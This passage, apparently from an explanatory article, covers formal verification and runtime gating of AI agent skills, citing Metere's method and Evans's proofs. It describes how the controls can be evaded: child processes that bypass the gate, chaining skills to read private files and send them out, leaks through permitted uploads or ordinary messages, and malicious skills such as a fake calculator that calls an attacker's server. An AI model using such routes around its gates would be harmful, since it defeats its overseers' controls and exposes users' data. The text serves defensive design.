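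*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) combines analysis of a skill's scripts with a gate that checks the agent's tool calls. If the analysis can't interpret some code, it treats that code as if it could do anything and withholds the highest verification level. The gate treats the model as a possible adversary and blocks any call outside the declared permissions. The user's software repeats the checks before accepting the skill, so it doesn't have to rely on the publisher's proof.

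In Metere's example, a skill for summarising web pages also saved them to a temporary folder without declaring that it would write files. The analysis detected the omission, and the operator could then change the script or add the permission.

The released software is weaker than the theory. It looks for known patterns in scripts, so an operation that no pattern covers could escape the analysis. It also searches every possible sequence of tool calls for violations, but only up to a set length. Ten permissions and eight calls already produce 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences. A missed violation matters more for a skill that reaches the top level, because the agent then stops asking the user to confirm irreversible actions within the skill's permissions.

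### Limits on the running agent

A scanner has to predict what a skill will do, but a monitor that restricts the running agent only has to detect a forbidden action when the agent attempts it, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such monitoring couldn't be perfect. The difficulty is defining rules that stop harmful actions without stopping useful ones.

If every action passes through a correctly working gate outside the model, the agent can do only what the gate permits. This holds for any model that reads the skill, even if the skill changed after approval. An agent that denies scripts all network access would stop the fake calculator from reaching the attacker's server, even if every scanner had passed it.

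The guarantee fails if an action can bypass the gate. A permitted command may start another program, so checking only the agent's original request isn't enough. The operating system or a sandbox has to enforce the same limits on the command and everything it starts. A flaw in the sandbox, or a rule that allows too much, would weaken the protection.

Limits on individual skills can also fail when the agent combines skills. It may read a private file with one skill and send the contents with another. To prevent this, the software running the agent would have to apply limits to the whole session, for instance by requiring confirmation for network access once the agent has read private data.

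Even a perfect gate can't stop harm that uses only permitted actions. The skill that recommended financial products for a commission needed no forbidden access. Metere acknowledges that an agent can also reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message, and that a user can be tricked into approving a harmful action.

Metere also calculates that an agent limited to *n* permissions can leak at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits per tool call, or about 3.5 bits for ten permissions. But this limit covers only the agent's choice of action type, not the data it sends, so a single permitted upload could contain an entire file.

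Some limits make mistakes easier to reverse. An agent can work on temporary copies of files, much as in Evans's proof, so a destructive skill can't damage the originals. But if the user wants to keep any changes, someone has to decide which are safe to copy back.
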